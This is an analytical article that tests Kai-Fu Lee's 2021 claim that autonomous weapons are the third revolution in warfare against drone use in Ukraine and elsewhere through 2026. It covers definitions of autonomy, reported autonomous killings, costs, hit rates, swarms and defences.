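# Kai-Fu Lee's 2021 forecast that autonomous weapons would be the third revolution in warfare

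## What Lee's essay says and what it means by an autonomous weapon

Kai-Fu Lee is a computer scientist who runs the venture-capital firm Sinovation Ventures. He was previously president of Google China and held senior posts at Microsoft, Apple and the computer maker SGI. On 11 September 2021, the twentieth anniversary of the 9/11 attacks, The Atlantic published his essay *The Third Revolution in Warfare*. In it he argued that autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without a person directing them, are the third revolution in warfare after gunpowder and nuclear arms. Lee began with suicide bombers and asked what would happen if attackers no longer needed anyone willing to die. He answered that a hobbyist could already build a weapon to replace the bomber.

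Lee adapted the essay from *AI 2041: Ten Visions for Our Future*, a book he wrote with the Chinese science-fiction novelist Chen Qiufan. It pairs Chen's stories, set about twenty years ahead, with Lee's commentary on the technology in each. The weapons material is in the chapter "Quantum Genocide", in which a terrorist carries out targeted killings of business elites and other prominent people. Lee likened the plot to the Unabomber, who mailed bombs to American academics and executives for years. The book as a whole is more cheerful. *Twenty Years From Now* (Parsons, 2021), an account of a talk Lee gave that October, describes the book as an attempt at a balanced view of AI by an author who feared that too much negativity could become self-fulfilling. Lee made an exception for autonomous weapons, and ended the essay by calling them the use of AI that "most clearly and deeply conflicts with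 our morals".

### An older phrase

Lee wrote in 2021 that autonomous weapons are the third revolution in warfare. He did not coin the phrase, which had appeared in two open letters from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. AI and robotics researchers signed the first, the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which the institute announced at an AI conference that July. They wrote that autonomous weapons "have been described as" the third revolution, so the description was already in use. The second was *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), addressed to the CCW, a treaty on particular kinds of weapon whose 128 parties decide by consensus. IEEE Spectrum's *Industry urges United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons* counted 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, from 26 countries,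 behind this letter. They wrote only that the weapons "threaten to become" the third revolution.

Much of the essay's content was older too. The 2015 signatories had predicted that because autonomous weapons need no rare or costly materials, they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists and warlords. They also said such weapons would suit assassination and the selective killing of an ethnic group, and worried that replacing soldiers with machines would make it easier to go to war. Lee added prices, real cases, an argument that nuclear-style deterrence would not work, and a comparison of three remedies (human approval of every lethal decision, a ban, and regulation).

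The 2015 open letter called a global arms race "virtually inevitable" if a major military power pushed ahead, and it presented the choice between starting the race and preventing it as still open. Lee quoted the conclusion without the "if" and treated the race as already under way. He also gave no timetable, although the letter had offered a rough one by describing deployment as feasible "within years, not decades".

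### Degrees of autonomy

By true autonomy, Lee meant that a weapon searches for a human being, decides to attack and kills "completely without human involvement". He considered land mines and guided missiles only a prelude, presumably because a mine kills with nobody watching but does not search, and a guided missile steers itself towards a target that a person has usually picked. "Completely" cannot be quite literal, since somebody has to build and launch any weapon. A sensible reading is that no person takes part between the start of the search and the death.

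The US Defense Department's definition is wider. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes it as covering weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The target may be a person, a tank or an incoming missile. The definition also covers weapons that an operator can stop, provided they can attack without the operator's input.

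An example helps to separate the degrees of autonomy. Suppose a unit with a small armed drone wants to destroy an ammunition truck on a road several kilometres away.

- **Human in the loop.** A person must approve each attack before it happens. The drone's software spots a truck and marks it on the operator's screen, but the drone does not strike until the operator agrees.
- **Semi-autonomous.** The operator picks out the truck, and the drone then homes in on it by itself, even if the radio link fails on the way. The software that steers this last stretch is called terminal guidance. The drone does the flying, but a person chose the truck.
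- **Fully autonomous.** The unit sends the drone to the road with a general instruction to attack military trucks. The software finds several vehicles, settles on one and strikes. Nobody in the unit knows beforehand which vehicle it will be, or whether it will really be a military truck.

The first two overlap, because choosing a target and approving an attack on it are often one act. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* treats "human in the loop" as a rough match for the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category. Supervised weapons, which have a human "on" the loop, fall between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous ones. A supervised drone will strike the truck unless the operator stops it, and the Pentagon counts it as autonomous. Even the third drone doesn't meet Lee's definition, because it hunts vehicles rather than people. It would meet the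 definition if it were instructed to find and kill soldiers, or one particular man.

The boundary is least clear where a person has chosen a group of targets. Under the Pentagon's rules, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a brigade that launches drones at a formation scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the operator or the drones selected the targets.

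Governments have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. On 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a group of government experts working under the CCW adopted a report on three years of sessions that includes a characterization of these weapons. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon, stress in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that a characterization is not yet a definition. The group's earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), gives a general idea of the characterization, describing a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Under the draft, a weapon still counted if a person had set the target's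 parameters beforehand or if it was used only against objects.

Shortly before the group adopted the final version, its chair explained how he understood the text, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He called it a "working characterization" and said that it covers systems based on what they can do, regardless of what their designers intended. He also said that a particular formation counts as a specific group of targets if the people planning the attack have identified it themselves. If they name only a category, and the system works out which objects belong to it and strikes them, the system is autonomous. This explanation resolves the truck example, but perhaps not the example of the scattered tanks.

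Whether a drone counts as an autonomous weapon can depend on whether the test is what it can do or how people use it. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a family of drones from the American company Anduril that can recognize and track targets by themselves. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. The Altius is plausibly an autonomous weapon if judged by what it might do, but people use it as a semi-autonomous one. Lee's wording describes an act of killing, so it does not cover a drone that could kill on its own but attacks only with an operator's approval. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that, contrary to a common belief, American policy does not require a human in the loop.

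### Lee's own examples

Lee named one autonomous weapon then in use, the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that circles over an area until it finds a radar transmitter and then dives into it. Just Security dates it to the early 1990s and considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. That seems right, because its operators choose the area and the type of target, and the weapon finds the particular radar. But the Harpy does not meet the definition Lee gives in the paragraph before, because it does not search for people, though it may well kill a radar's crew. If Lee had meant autonomy in the Pentagon's wider sense, the revolution he forecast would have begun about thirty years before his essay. Horowitz and Kahn would go back further, to ship-defence guns and Patriot missile batteries of the 1980s that can detect and fire on incoming threats faster than any human.

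His second example, from the short film *Slaughterbots*, fits perfectly but is fictional. In the film, bird-sized drones seek out a particular person and fire a small charge into the skull. Lee insisted that such drones were real and wrote, as proof, that "one such drone" nearly killed the president of Venezuela in 2018.

The weakest step in the essay is its use of the Caracas attack. In August 2018 drones carrying explosives blew up near a military parade in Caracas where President Nicolás Maduro was speaking. He was unhurt. People reportedly flew the drones by remote control, and if so, people found the target and decided to attack it. The 2015 open letter, which Lee cites, expressly excludes from autonomous weapons remotely piloted drones "for which humans make all targeting decisions". The attack does support a different and serious claim, that a small group with modest means could threaten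 a head of state from the air. But that threat comes from cheap drones and doesn't depend on targeting software. Lee tends to conflate low cost with autonomy, and much of the later evidence on his forecast is more about cost.

### The claims

Leaving aside his moral argument, Lee made six claims that events can bear on. In the order of the essay, and close to his wording, they are:

1. **The $1,000 assassin.** An experienced hobbyist could build a drone that seeks out and kills a chosen person "today" for less than $1,000, from parts and open-source software available online.
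2. **Unstoppable swarms.** Autonomous weapons will become more intelligent, more precise, faster and cheaper. They will also learn to form swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with one another, and this will make their missions "virtually unstoppable".
3. **Half a city for $10 million.** An attacker could "theoretically" pay as little as $10 million for 10,000 drones which, as a swarm, would be able to destroy half a city.
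4. **Faster war.** Greater autonomy will speed up war, and so increase casualties, and will potentially lead to disastrous escalation, including nuclear war.
5. **An inevitable arms race.** Countries will feel compelled to compete because they can be nearly certain that their adversaries will build these weapons, and low costs will let smaller states join in. Lee quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who expected "platforms deployed in the millions".
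6. **No deterrence.** Fear of retaliation restrains a nuclear power from striking first. It will not restrain the user of autonomous weapons, because a surprise attack may be untraceable and may come from terrorists.

The $10 million figure appears to be 10,000 drones multiplied by $1,000 each, with no allowance for the cost of launching or coordinating them. The damage estimate is harder to reconstruct. If each drone kills one person, as in the film, 10,000 drones kill at most 10,000 people, which is half of a small town. The drones would have to carry much more explosive to destroy half of a city, and there is no reason to think a drone able to lift it would still cost $1,000.

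Lee granted that autonomous weapons have benefits. They can save soldiers' lives by fighting in their place, and they can defend against assassins. A responsible military could also use them to hit only combatants and spare civilians, children and its own troops. Lee compared this last use to a car that brakes for its driver when a crash is imminent, which is an odd fit because the car's system corrects a human, while an autonomous weapon acts without one. He thought the drawbacks were far greater. He argued that machines should not take human life, that killing becomes easier when the killer risks nothing, and that it is unclear who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person. The first of these is a moral judgement, so no record of drone strikes could confirm or refute it.

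The six claims also refer to different times. Only the claim that a hobbyist could build a $1,000 assassin is about what was possible in September 2021, and the Caracas attack, Lee's only real case, does not show that it was. The price of the city-killing swarm could refer to the present or the future, because Lee put the cost in the conditional and had just said that drones "will" learn to swarm. His argument about deterrence is in the present tense but concerns attacks that had not yet happened. The claims about unstoppable swarms, faster war and the full course of the arms race are about the future.

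Lee gave no dates for his claims about the future. He wrote only of the "near-term future" and of "alarming speed", and although the book looks ahead to 2041, he did not tie any claim in the essay to that year. Five years of war can therefore bear some of the claims out but can hardly refute them. His hedges make them even harder to refute. Escalation that will "potentially" end in nuclear war is compatible with no nuclear war at all, and an attack that "may" be untraceable could still be a future one, even if every attack so far has a known author. Evidence since 2021 can show whether events have moved in the direction he described, and whether the cause was the one he named, weapons that search, decide and kill with no person involved.

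## Whether drones now kill without a human decision

In the war in Ukraine, software routinely steers drones into their targets, but a person nearly always picks the target first. Drones that pick their own targets also exist, and both sides have tried them in combat. The claim that such drones have killed people rests mainly on three reported cases, in Libya in 2020, Chasiv Yar in 2024 and Zaporizhzhia in 2026. The Zaporizhzhia case has the best evidence, but it is a poor match for what Lee described.

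### How person and machine divide an attack

For a small drone to hit something, a person or a program has to fly it to the area, find possible targets, choose one, and steer the drone into it. The pilot of an ordinary FPV drone does all of this through its camera. Software can take over any of these steps. It can navigate by satellite signals or by comparing the ground below with stored images, mark whatever looks like a truck, choose one, and hold the drone on course until impact. Only choosing the target is a decision to attack. Under Lee's definition of an autonomous weapon, a machine must find, choose and home in on the target, and the target must be a human being.

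Armies automated the homing first, largely because of jamming. Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) quotes an essay in which Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served for six months with a Ukrainian FPV team, called standard drones "highly susceptible" to jamming. The radio link is most likely to fail near the end of the flight, when the drone drops towards the ground and nears the jammers around its target. If the pilot loses the picture then, the drone is usually wasted. Ukrainian developers began working on AI as a solution in mid-2023, according to an earlier Trench Art article (2026).

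Homing is also the easiest part to automate. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how it works on the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone. The software follows the chosen object in the camera's image and corrects the drone's course. It cannot tell a tank from a tractor, but it doesn't have to, because a person has already decided that the object is worth hitting.

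Fibre-optic control also protects drones from jamming, and it requires no autonomy. The drone unspools a thin cable as it flies, so there is no radio signal to jam and the pilot keeps control until impact. CSIS notes that the cable adds weight, which leaves less room for explosives and shortens the flight, whereas homing software gives similar protection without these drawbacks. Some Ukrainian units have instead fitted drones with Starlink satellite terminals. Jamming is therefore a reason to automate the last stretch of a flight, but it does not force an army to let a machine choose the target.

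Resisting jamming is only one reason to use the software. In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov, which attacks Russian supply trucks far behind the front, said he valued it partly because it lets a crew launch several drones at once. He put electronic warfare at roughly 10 per cent of all efforts against drones. Russian troops also use nets, interceptor drones and shotguns.

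Terminal guidance is now standard on some models. According to CSIS, every mass-produced version of the Molniya has it. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version, the Molniya-2, in September 2025 alone, though on many of those flights the pilot may have stayed in control to the end. In Ukraine, the company NORDA Dynamics had reportedly delivered more than 50,000 homing modules to frontline units by early 2026, but the country builds drones by the million. Mykhailo Fedorov, who became defence minister a few months later, told Resilience Media in October 2025 that the government ultimately wanted machine vision and AI on "100%" of frontline drones, so the share at the time was presumably well below that. There is no good public figure for the share of strikes that use terminal guidance in late 2026.

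### Libya, 2020

In March 2021 a UN Panel of Experts reported on the civil war in Libya, where forces allied with the government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, had driven back those of General Khalifa Haftar. In the passage that made the report famous, which Utrecht University reproduces, the panel wrote that retreating convoys "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish attack drone. The panel added that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

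Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that autonomous weapons killed anyone, though many readers took this passage as a report of the first such killing. The word "or" leaves open which weapons hit the convoys, and "remotely" suggests that an operator controlled at least some of the attacks. The remark about programming describes how people had set up the weapon, but doesn't establish that it attacked in that mode. The panel was firmer in a second sentence, quoted in a press report held by the AI Incident Database, which says that both kinds of weapon subjected the retreating soldiers to "continual harassment". The panel therefore apparently believed that autonomous weapons took part.

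The passage takes up a few lines of a 548-page document. According to another press report in the AI Incident Database, the Kargu-2 can also fly under manual control, so finding one on the battlefield doesn't show whether a person chose its target. Rešlová, in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case for law students, says only that such a weapon "might have been deployed". Even so, the panel's report would have been a better example for Lee than the Caracas attack. It had been public for six months when his essay appeared, but he did not use it.

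### Chasiv Yar, around 2024

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) made the second case public in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a one-off test two years earlier in which the operators set drones to destroy anything in a given area. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones were switched to what the developers called "Terminator mode" and cut their communications link near Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut. They used onboard AI to find and attack targets, and reportedly killed Russian soldiers.

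If the test happened as Kokhanovskyy described it, it comes very close to Lee's definition, because people chose only the area and the drones found and attacked whatever was there, including soldiers. The instruction, though, covered objects as well as people.

But the evidence is the account of one man, who makes drones for a living. The date is given only as "around mid-2024". The deaths are especially hard to check because a drone that has cut its link sends back no video of its strike, so somebody must have inferred them, presumably from what others saw of the area afterwards. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and has little reason to, since its official position is that it fields no weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Small Wars Journal adds that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of target interception, which is hard to reconcile with the tens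 of thousands of homing modules on its drones.

### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone crashed into a wall beside a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Seven weeks later, in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported that Ukrainian officials and drone experts believed people had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. They believed that once it was close, it chose the exact object to hit by itself, most likely the propane tanks.

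Several kinds of evidence support this. The drones in this series of attacks had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reports that the one that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that the company sells to students and developers for a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said they could read the module from the attack because it was not encrypted. It held images of the terrain along the route and code showing which kinds of objects the drone was trained to recognize and attack.

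The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that no pilot was steering, but they do not show that the drone chose a target. A drone that used stored terrain images to reach a fixed point on the map would also need a computer and no antenna. The recognition code distinguishes the two explanations, but the only public evidence for it is the account of the Ukrainian officials who examined it. Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the Times article.

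Another gap in the evidence is that the drone never reached its target, so the claim that it was heading for the tanks is an inference from its training. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station. The evidence is still much better than for Libya or Chasiv Yar, because the place and date are known, the victims are named, and outsiders have seen the hardware.

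The attack does not fit Lee's definition well, even if every detail in the Ukrainian account is right. People chose to send an armed drone to a petrol station in a city, so the killing was not "completely without human involvement". That choice did more than any other to endanger Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii. The software was searching for propane tanks, not people, and the three died because they were close to a wall that the drone failed to avoid, much as people die when a missile goes astray.

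Whether the attack meets the Pentagon's wider definition depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the station, people selected it and the drone only picked an aiming point, as a semi-autonomous drone might. If the target was a tank there, the drone selected it. The UN chair's distinction between identified objects and a mere category does not settle this, because the Russians appear to have named one station and left the software to find a certain kind of object there. It seems better to call the drone autonomous, because its operators could not have known exactly what it would hit and, without a link, could not call it off. A pilot watching through the camera might have noticed the wall or the people.

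### Trials on both sides

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called Zaporizhzhia the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Her claim is limited to civilian deaths because CSIS had already concluded that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat, the V2U, a loitering munition that searches for targets by camera. Examples that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of outside communication.

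CSIS also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. CSIS treats this as a case of drones selecting their own target. But V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 still carried mobile-network modems, so an operator could have intervened.

Ukrainian officials cited by Meduza say Russia has been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Local air-defence officers told Kramer that the test drones have targeted pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, and military recruitment centres. Fedorov, whom President Zelensky had just dismissed as defence minister, told Kramer that a Ukrainian drone that chooses its targets with no radio link to a pilot had made test strikes in occupied Crimea (*Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister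 Says*, 2026). Ukraine had not put it into mass production. Meduza found no reports of deaths from these strikes.

The Hornet, an American attack drone, is harder to classify. Perennial Autonomy, a company owned by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, makes it, and Ukrainian units have flown it since spring 2025, according to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*. By the summer of 2026 it had become one of their main weapons against Russian supply trucks. Commanders told NV that in some areas it had raised the number of successful strikes tenfold. Trench Art describes Hornets as hunting trucks "autonomously".

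The Azov officer gave a more restrained account, saying that the software can recognize a type of vehicle and attack it without an operator, but that his corps reserves the decision to strike "exclusively" for the operator. Earlier in the same answer, he had said that a person "usually" makes that decision. An outsider cannot check which word is right, because the drone and its software are the same either way. At Zaporizhzhia, the missing antenna ruled out a pilot, but the wreckage of a Hornet with a satellite link would not show whether an operator had made the decision. Russian crews have started painting trucks with white stripes and swirls to confuse the software.

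The reports suggest the following division of work:

| Drone | Reaching the area | Finding targets | Choosing one | Homing in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV drone | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot |
| Molniya with terminal guidance | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
| Hornet, under Azov's stated policy | Pilot and software | Pilot and software | Pilot | Software |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Software, to a station people chose | Software | Software | Software |
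| Chasiv Yar, around 2024 | Not reported | Software, in an area people set | Software | Software |

Full autonomy is therefore still experimental in late 2026, though it has come closer quickly. In March 2025 Bondar, who had worked in Ukraine's defence ministry, said in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that it was "really far from actual deployment". Three months later, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* still described drones as needing an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. By summer 2026 both armies were trying to do without one. Russia may need little new hardware to move from trials to regular use, because the drones over Zaporizhzhia were Molniyas, a model it already launches by the thousand. But the software may be unreliable, since the one attack known in detail ended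 at the wrong wall.

Lee wrote in 2021 that the danger was already present. If he meant that machines were already hunting and killing people, the only evidence at the time was the ambiguous passage on Libya. On that reading, he was about three years early if Kokhanovskyy's story is true, and more than three if it is not, since neither the V2U nor the Zaporizhzhia drone is known to have searched for a person and killed one. A more generous reading is that he meant armies could already use machines this way. The UN panel's description of the Kargu-2 gives that reading some support, but the Kargu-2 is a military drone from an established manufacturer, and Lee had claimed that a hobbyist could build the weapon at home.

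## Whether cheap drones and swarms have changed war as Lee expected

Lee's price estimate has held up well. A radio-controlled FPV drone costs from about $350, according to the Kyiv Independent, and Chiu (2026) reports that Ukraine destroyed a $19 million Russian Mi-28 helicopter with a $400 one. A person flies these drones, but the small computers in the drones over Zaporizhzhia sell for a few hundred dollars, so the parts for a self-steering version could still cost less than $1,000.

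It is less clear whether a hobbyist could build such a drone. In March 2024, as a warning, the entrepreneur Luis Wenus showed a small unarmed drone that he and a friend had programmed within hours to spot and chase people. It did much of what Lee described, but a weapon would also need explosives and would have to find a particular person outdoors. There is no public record of a home-made drone that has done this.

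### Output and casualties

Lee quoted Stuart Russell's expectation of "platforms deployed in the millions", which has come true for piloted drones. President Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimates that Ukraine will make 8 to 9 million FPV drones alone in 2026, and Ukrainian intelligence says Russia plans to make 7.3 million (RBC-Ukraine, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*).

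All of these numbers are rough and come from one side of the war. The Institute for the Study of War puts Ukraine's 2025 output of FPV drones at close to 3 million, while Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, puts it at 4.5 million.

Drones also cause most of the casualties. The Ukrainian General Staff counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded in September 2026, and attributed 32,739, about 70 per cent, to drones. Rushton (2026), in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, explains that units record each drone hit on video and that Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-innovation body, verifies it. Units earn points for verified hits and exchange the points for equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many hits as they can. The total is an estimate of enemy losses, so the true share could be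 higher or lower.

Evidence from the other side of the front is thinner. A Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert cited by the Institute for the Study of War reported in 2025 that FPV attacks along roads caused 70 per cent of the injuries at one medical facility near Pokrovsk. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports a figure of 95 per cent from former defence minister Fedorov, but this is the drones' share of strikes, so it isn't comparable with the casualty figures.

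People fly most of these drones. Russia had about 80,000 people in its drone units and planned to have 165,000, according to Forces News. The casualty figures therefore support Lee's claim that such weapons would be cheap and deadly much more strongly than his claim that they would be autonomous.

### What a hit costs

A successful drone attack costs more on average than the price of one drone, because most drones miss. RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a London think tank's study of the fighting in 2024, found that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their target. At that rate, each hit costs on average 2.5 to 5 times the price of one drone.

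Ukraine's totals for 2025 suggest a newer rate of about one hit for every three drones. DroneXL (2026) reports 819,737 strikes confirmed on video, and Molloy puts Ukraine's consumption at more than 200,000 drones a month, or at least 2.4 million over the year. The rate is only a rough guide, since a drone that drops bombs and returns can score several hits, and some hits go unfilmed.

Fibre-optic drones cost much more. The Kyiv Independent says the price of a 50-kilometre spool of cable has risen from $300 to $2,500. Army Technology says these drones reportedly miss up to 80 per cent of the time.

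| Drone | Price | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio FPV, RUSI's low rate | $400 | 20% | $2,000 |
| Radio FPV, 2025 totals | $400 | 34% | about $1,200 |
| Radio FPV, RUSI's high rate | $400 | 40% | $1,000 |
| Fibre-optic FPV with a 50 km spool | about $2,850 | 20% | about $14,000 |

Even the last figure is small beside the price of a tank. But many attacks fail, and those that succeed do not always achieve much. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), Jakub Jajcay, the Slovak volunteer, reported a hit rate of 43 per cent from statistics he kept on his own team. The rate fell to between 20 and 30 per cent once he included missions the team had to turn down because of weather, faults or jamming. He also estimated that most of the team's successful attacks were on targets that another weapon, usually a mortar or a bomber drone, had already hit.

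### Half a city

At 1.5 kilograms of explosive each, Lee's 10,000 drones for $10 million would carry 15 tonnes in total. The Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, a thousand times as much. This comparison slightly understates the damage the drones could do, because many small charges spread over a city waste less of their force than one enormous blast. But a 1.5-kilogram charge wrecks a vehicle or a room, and would rarely bring down a building.

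Russia's attacks on Ukraine have partly tested Lee's idea that a drone swarm could wipe out half a city, though with much larger drones. Russia launched about 810 drones and decoys on the night of 7 September 2025, according to the Ukrainian air force. Many of the drones carried warheads of 50 kilograms or more, but no city came close to losing half its buildings.

If "half a city" means half its people, 10,000 drones could kill at most 10,000 at one victim each, and the hit rates above lower that to between 2,000 and 4,000. That would be an atrocity on the scale of 9/11, but far short of half a city. The claim could also mean that drones could stop a city from functioning by striking the few sites it most depends on. This is the most plausible version, but "wipe out", Lee's phrase, is an odd way to describe it.

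### How well defences work

Armies stop most drones, but their defences take a great deal of effort and have to change constantly. Jamming was the main defence early in the war and is still a common reason drones miss. Molloy found that electronic warfare along the front is now too thin to cover all the radio frequencies FPV drones use, and fibre-optic drones are immune to it. Both armies have hung nets over long stretches of supply road. The nets protect vehicles until a drone pilot finds a gap or somebody has to drive beyond them. Soldiers carry shotguns as a last resort.

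Interceptor drones have done best against the large, slow drones that Russia sends at cities. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that the Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity, buys interceptors for less than $2,000 each and says they bring down the Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed. A Geran costs tens of thousands of dollars, so the defender spends less than the attacker, but the same interceptor would cost more than a $400 FPV drone.

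Prepared defences stop most long-range drones. Fried's *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield* puts the interception rate at 70 to 90 per cent. RUSI researchers found that about 10 per cent of Ukraine's strike drones reach well-defended targets in Russia, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Ukraine often launches more than 100 drones along one line of approach to exhaust the defences there. Defences have also reduced the hit rate of the American-supplied GMLRS guided rocket, from nearly 70 per cent in 2022 to often about 8 per cent in 2025.

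An attack can succeed even when nearly all of its drones fail. If each of 100 drones has an independent 10 per cent chance of arriving, ten get through on average, and the chance that none does is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. Real chances are not independent, because a good defence stops many drones at once, but armies launch so many to make it likely that some get through. Plichta, writing in the RUSI Journal in 2025, found that Ukraine's long-range drones did severe harm to Russia despite their vulnerability. Lee's "virtually unstoppable" is therefore wrong about individual drones but closer to right about large attacks. He expected both "teamwork and redundancy" to make swarms hard to stop, but so far their success has come almost entirely from redundancy.

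### Swarms and mass launches

In a true swarm, drones exchange information and divide the work among themselves. The drones launched en masse in Ukraine mostly don't do this. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military AI, told 80,000 Hours that drones there are mostly under remote control and "not really working cooperatively in any way". He added that 10,000 drones finding targets independently would be very different from 10,000 working together.

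Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025 is a good example of a mass drone launch. Science at Risk's *The FPV war* (2026) cites the Ukrainian security service's claim that it used 117 quadcopters and hit 41 aircraft at four airfields. American officials thought the number of aircraft hit was closer to 20. Zelensky said each drone had its own pilot, which would mean the drones were not a swarm.

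Ukraine has used true swarms too, on a much smaller scale. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian troops had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times to coordinate drones in combat. A typical mission involved three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs. The largest involved eight, less than a thousandth as many as in Lee's swarm. People chose the target, and the drones coordinated the timing of their strikes among themselves. Swarmer had tested the software with 25 drones. Larger swarms may follow, and Britain has signed a deal to use Ukrainian battlefield data to develop them.

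### The dispute over *Slaughterbots*

Scharre had doubted the swarm scenario well before Lee wrote about it. Russell and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots* in November 2017, and a month later Scharre responded in IEEE Spectrum with *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"*. He accepted that the basic technology was within reach. But he argued that the film's mass killings could happen only if governments mass-produced tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, nobody found a good defence, governments failed to keep the weapons from terrorists, and terrorists managed large coordinated attacks.

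Russell and three colleagues replied in the same magazine in January 2018. They argued that small autonomous weapons could be used for mass murder even if armies mass-produced them only for ordinary military reasons, because some would end up with other users, as rifles do. Terrorists would not need to be good at coordination, because the software would coordinate the attack.

Events have supported part of each side's argument. Russell and his colleagues were right that armies would want small lethal drones in enormous numbers without planning to use them as weapons of mass destruction. Scharre was right that defenders would adapt, though the defences in Ukraine protect soldiers and supply roads better than they would protect a crowd in a city that expected no attack. No terrorist group is known to have launched even hundreds of drones in a coordinated attack. That favours Scharre for now,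 but it does not settle the argument about software, because software that coordinates drones is only beginning to work for armies.

### Armed groups and other wars

Small groups have gained access to drones. In November 2021, two months after Lee's essay, drones carrying explosives attacked the Baghdad home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, who survived. Suspicion fell on Iranian-backed militias. As with the Caracas attack, nothing suggests that the drones found him by themselves. Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on Israeli observation posts during its 7 October 2023 attack. The Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War* cites reports on that attack, on drones that hunt Israeli troops in Lebanon, and on an FPV attack on an American base in Iraq in March 2026.

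Sudan's civil war shows how deadly drones can be in a poor country. In September 2025 a drone strike on a mosque in the besieged city of El Fasher killed more than 70 people. Local rescuers blamed the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with the army. In the 2026 war against Iran, the best-known drone was the Shahed. Just Security notes that Iran developed it under sanctions, using components anyone can order online, and that the United States produced its own low-cost copy within months of taking captured ones apart. This strongly supports Lee's view that low cost would bring in new users. However, the Shahed normally flies to coordinates set by people, so it isn't an autonomous weapon in his sense.

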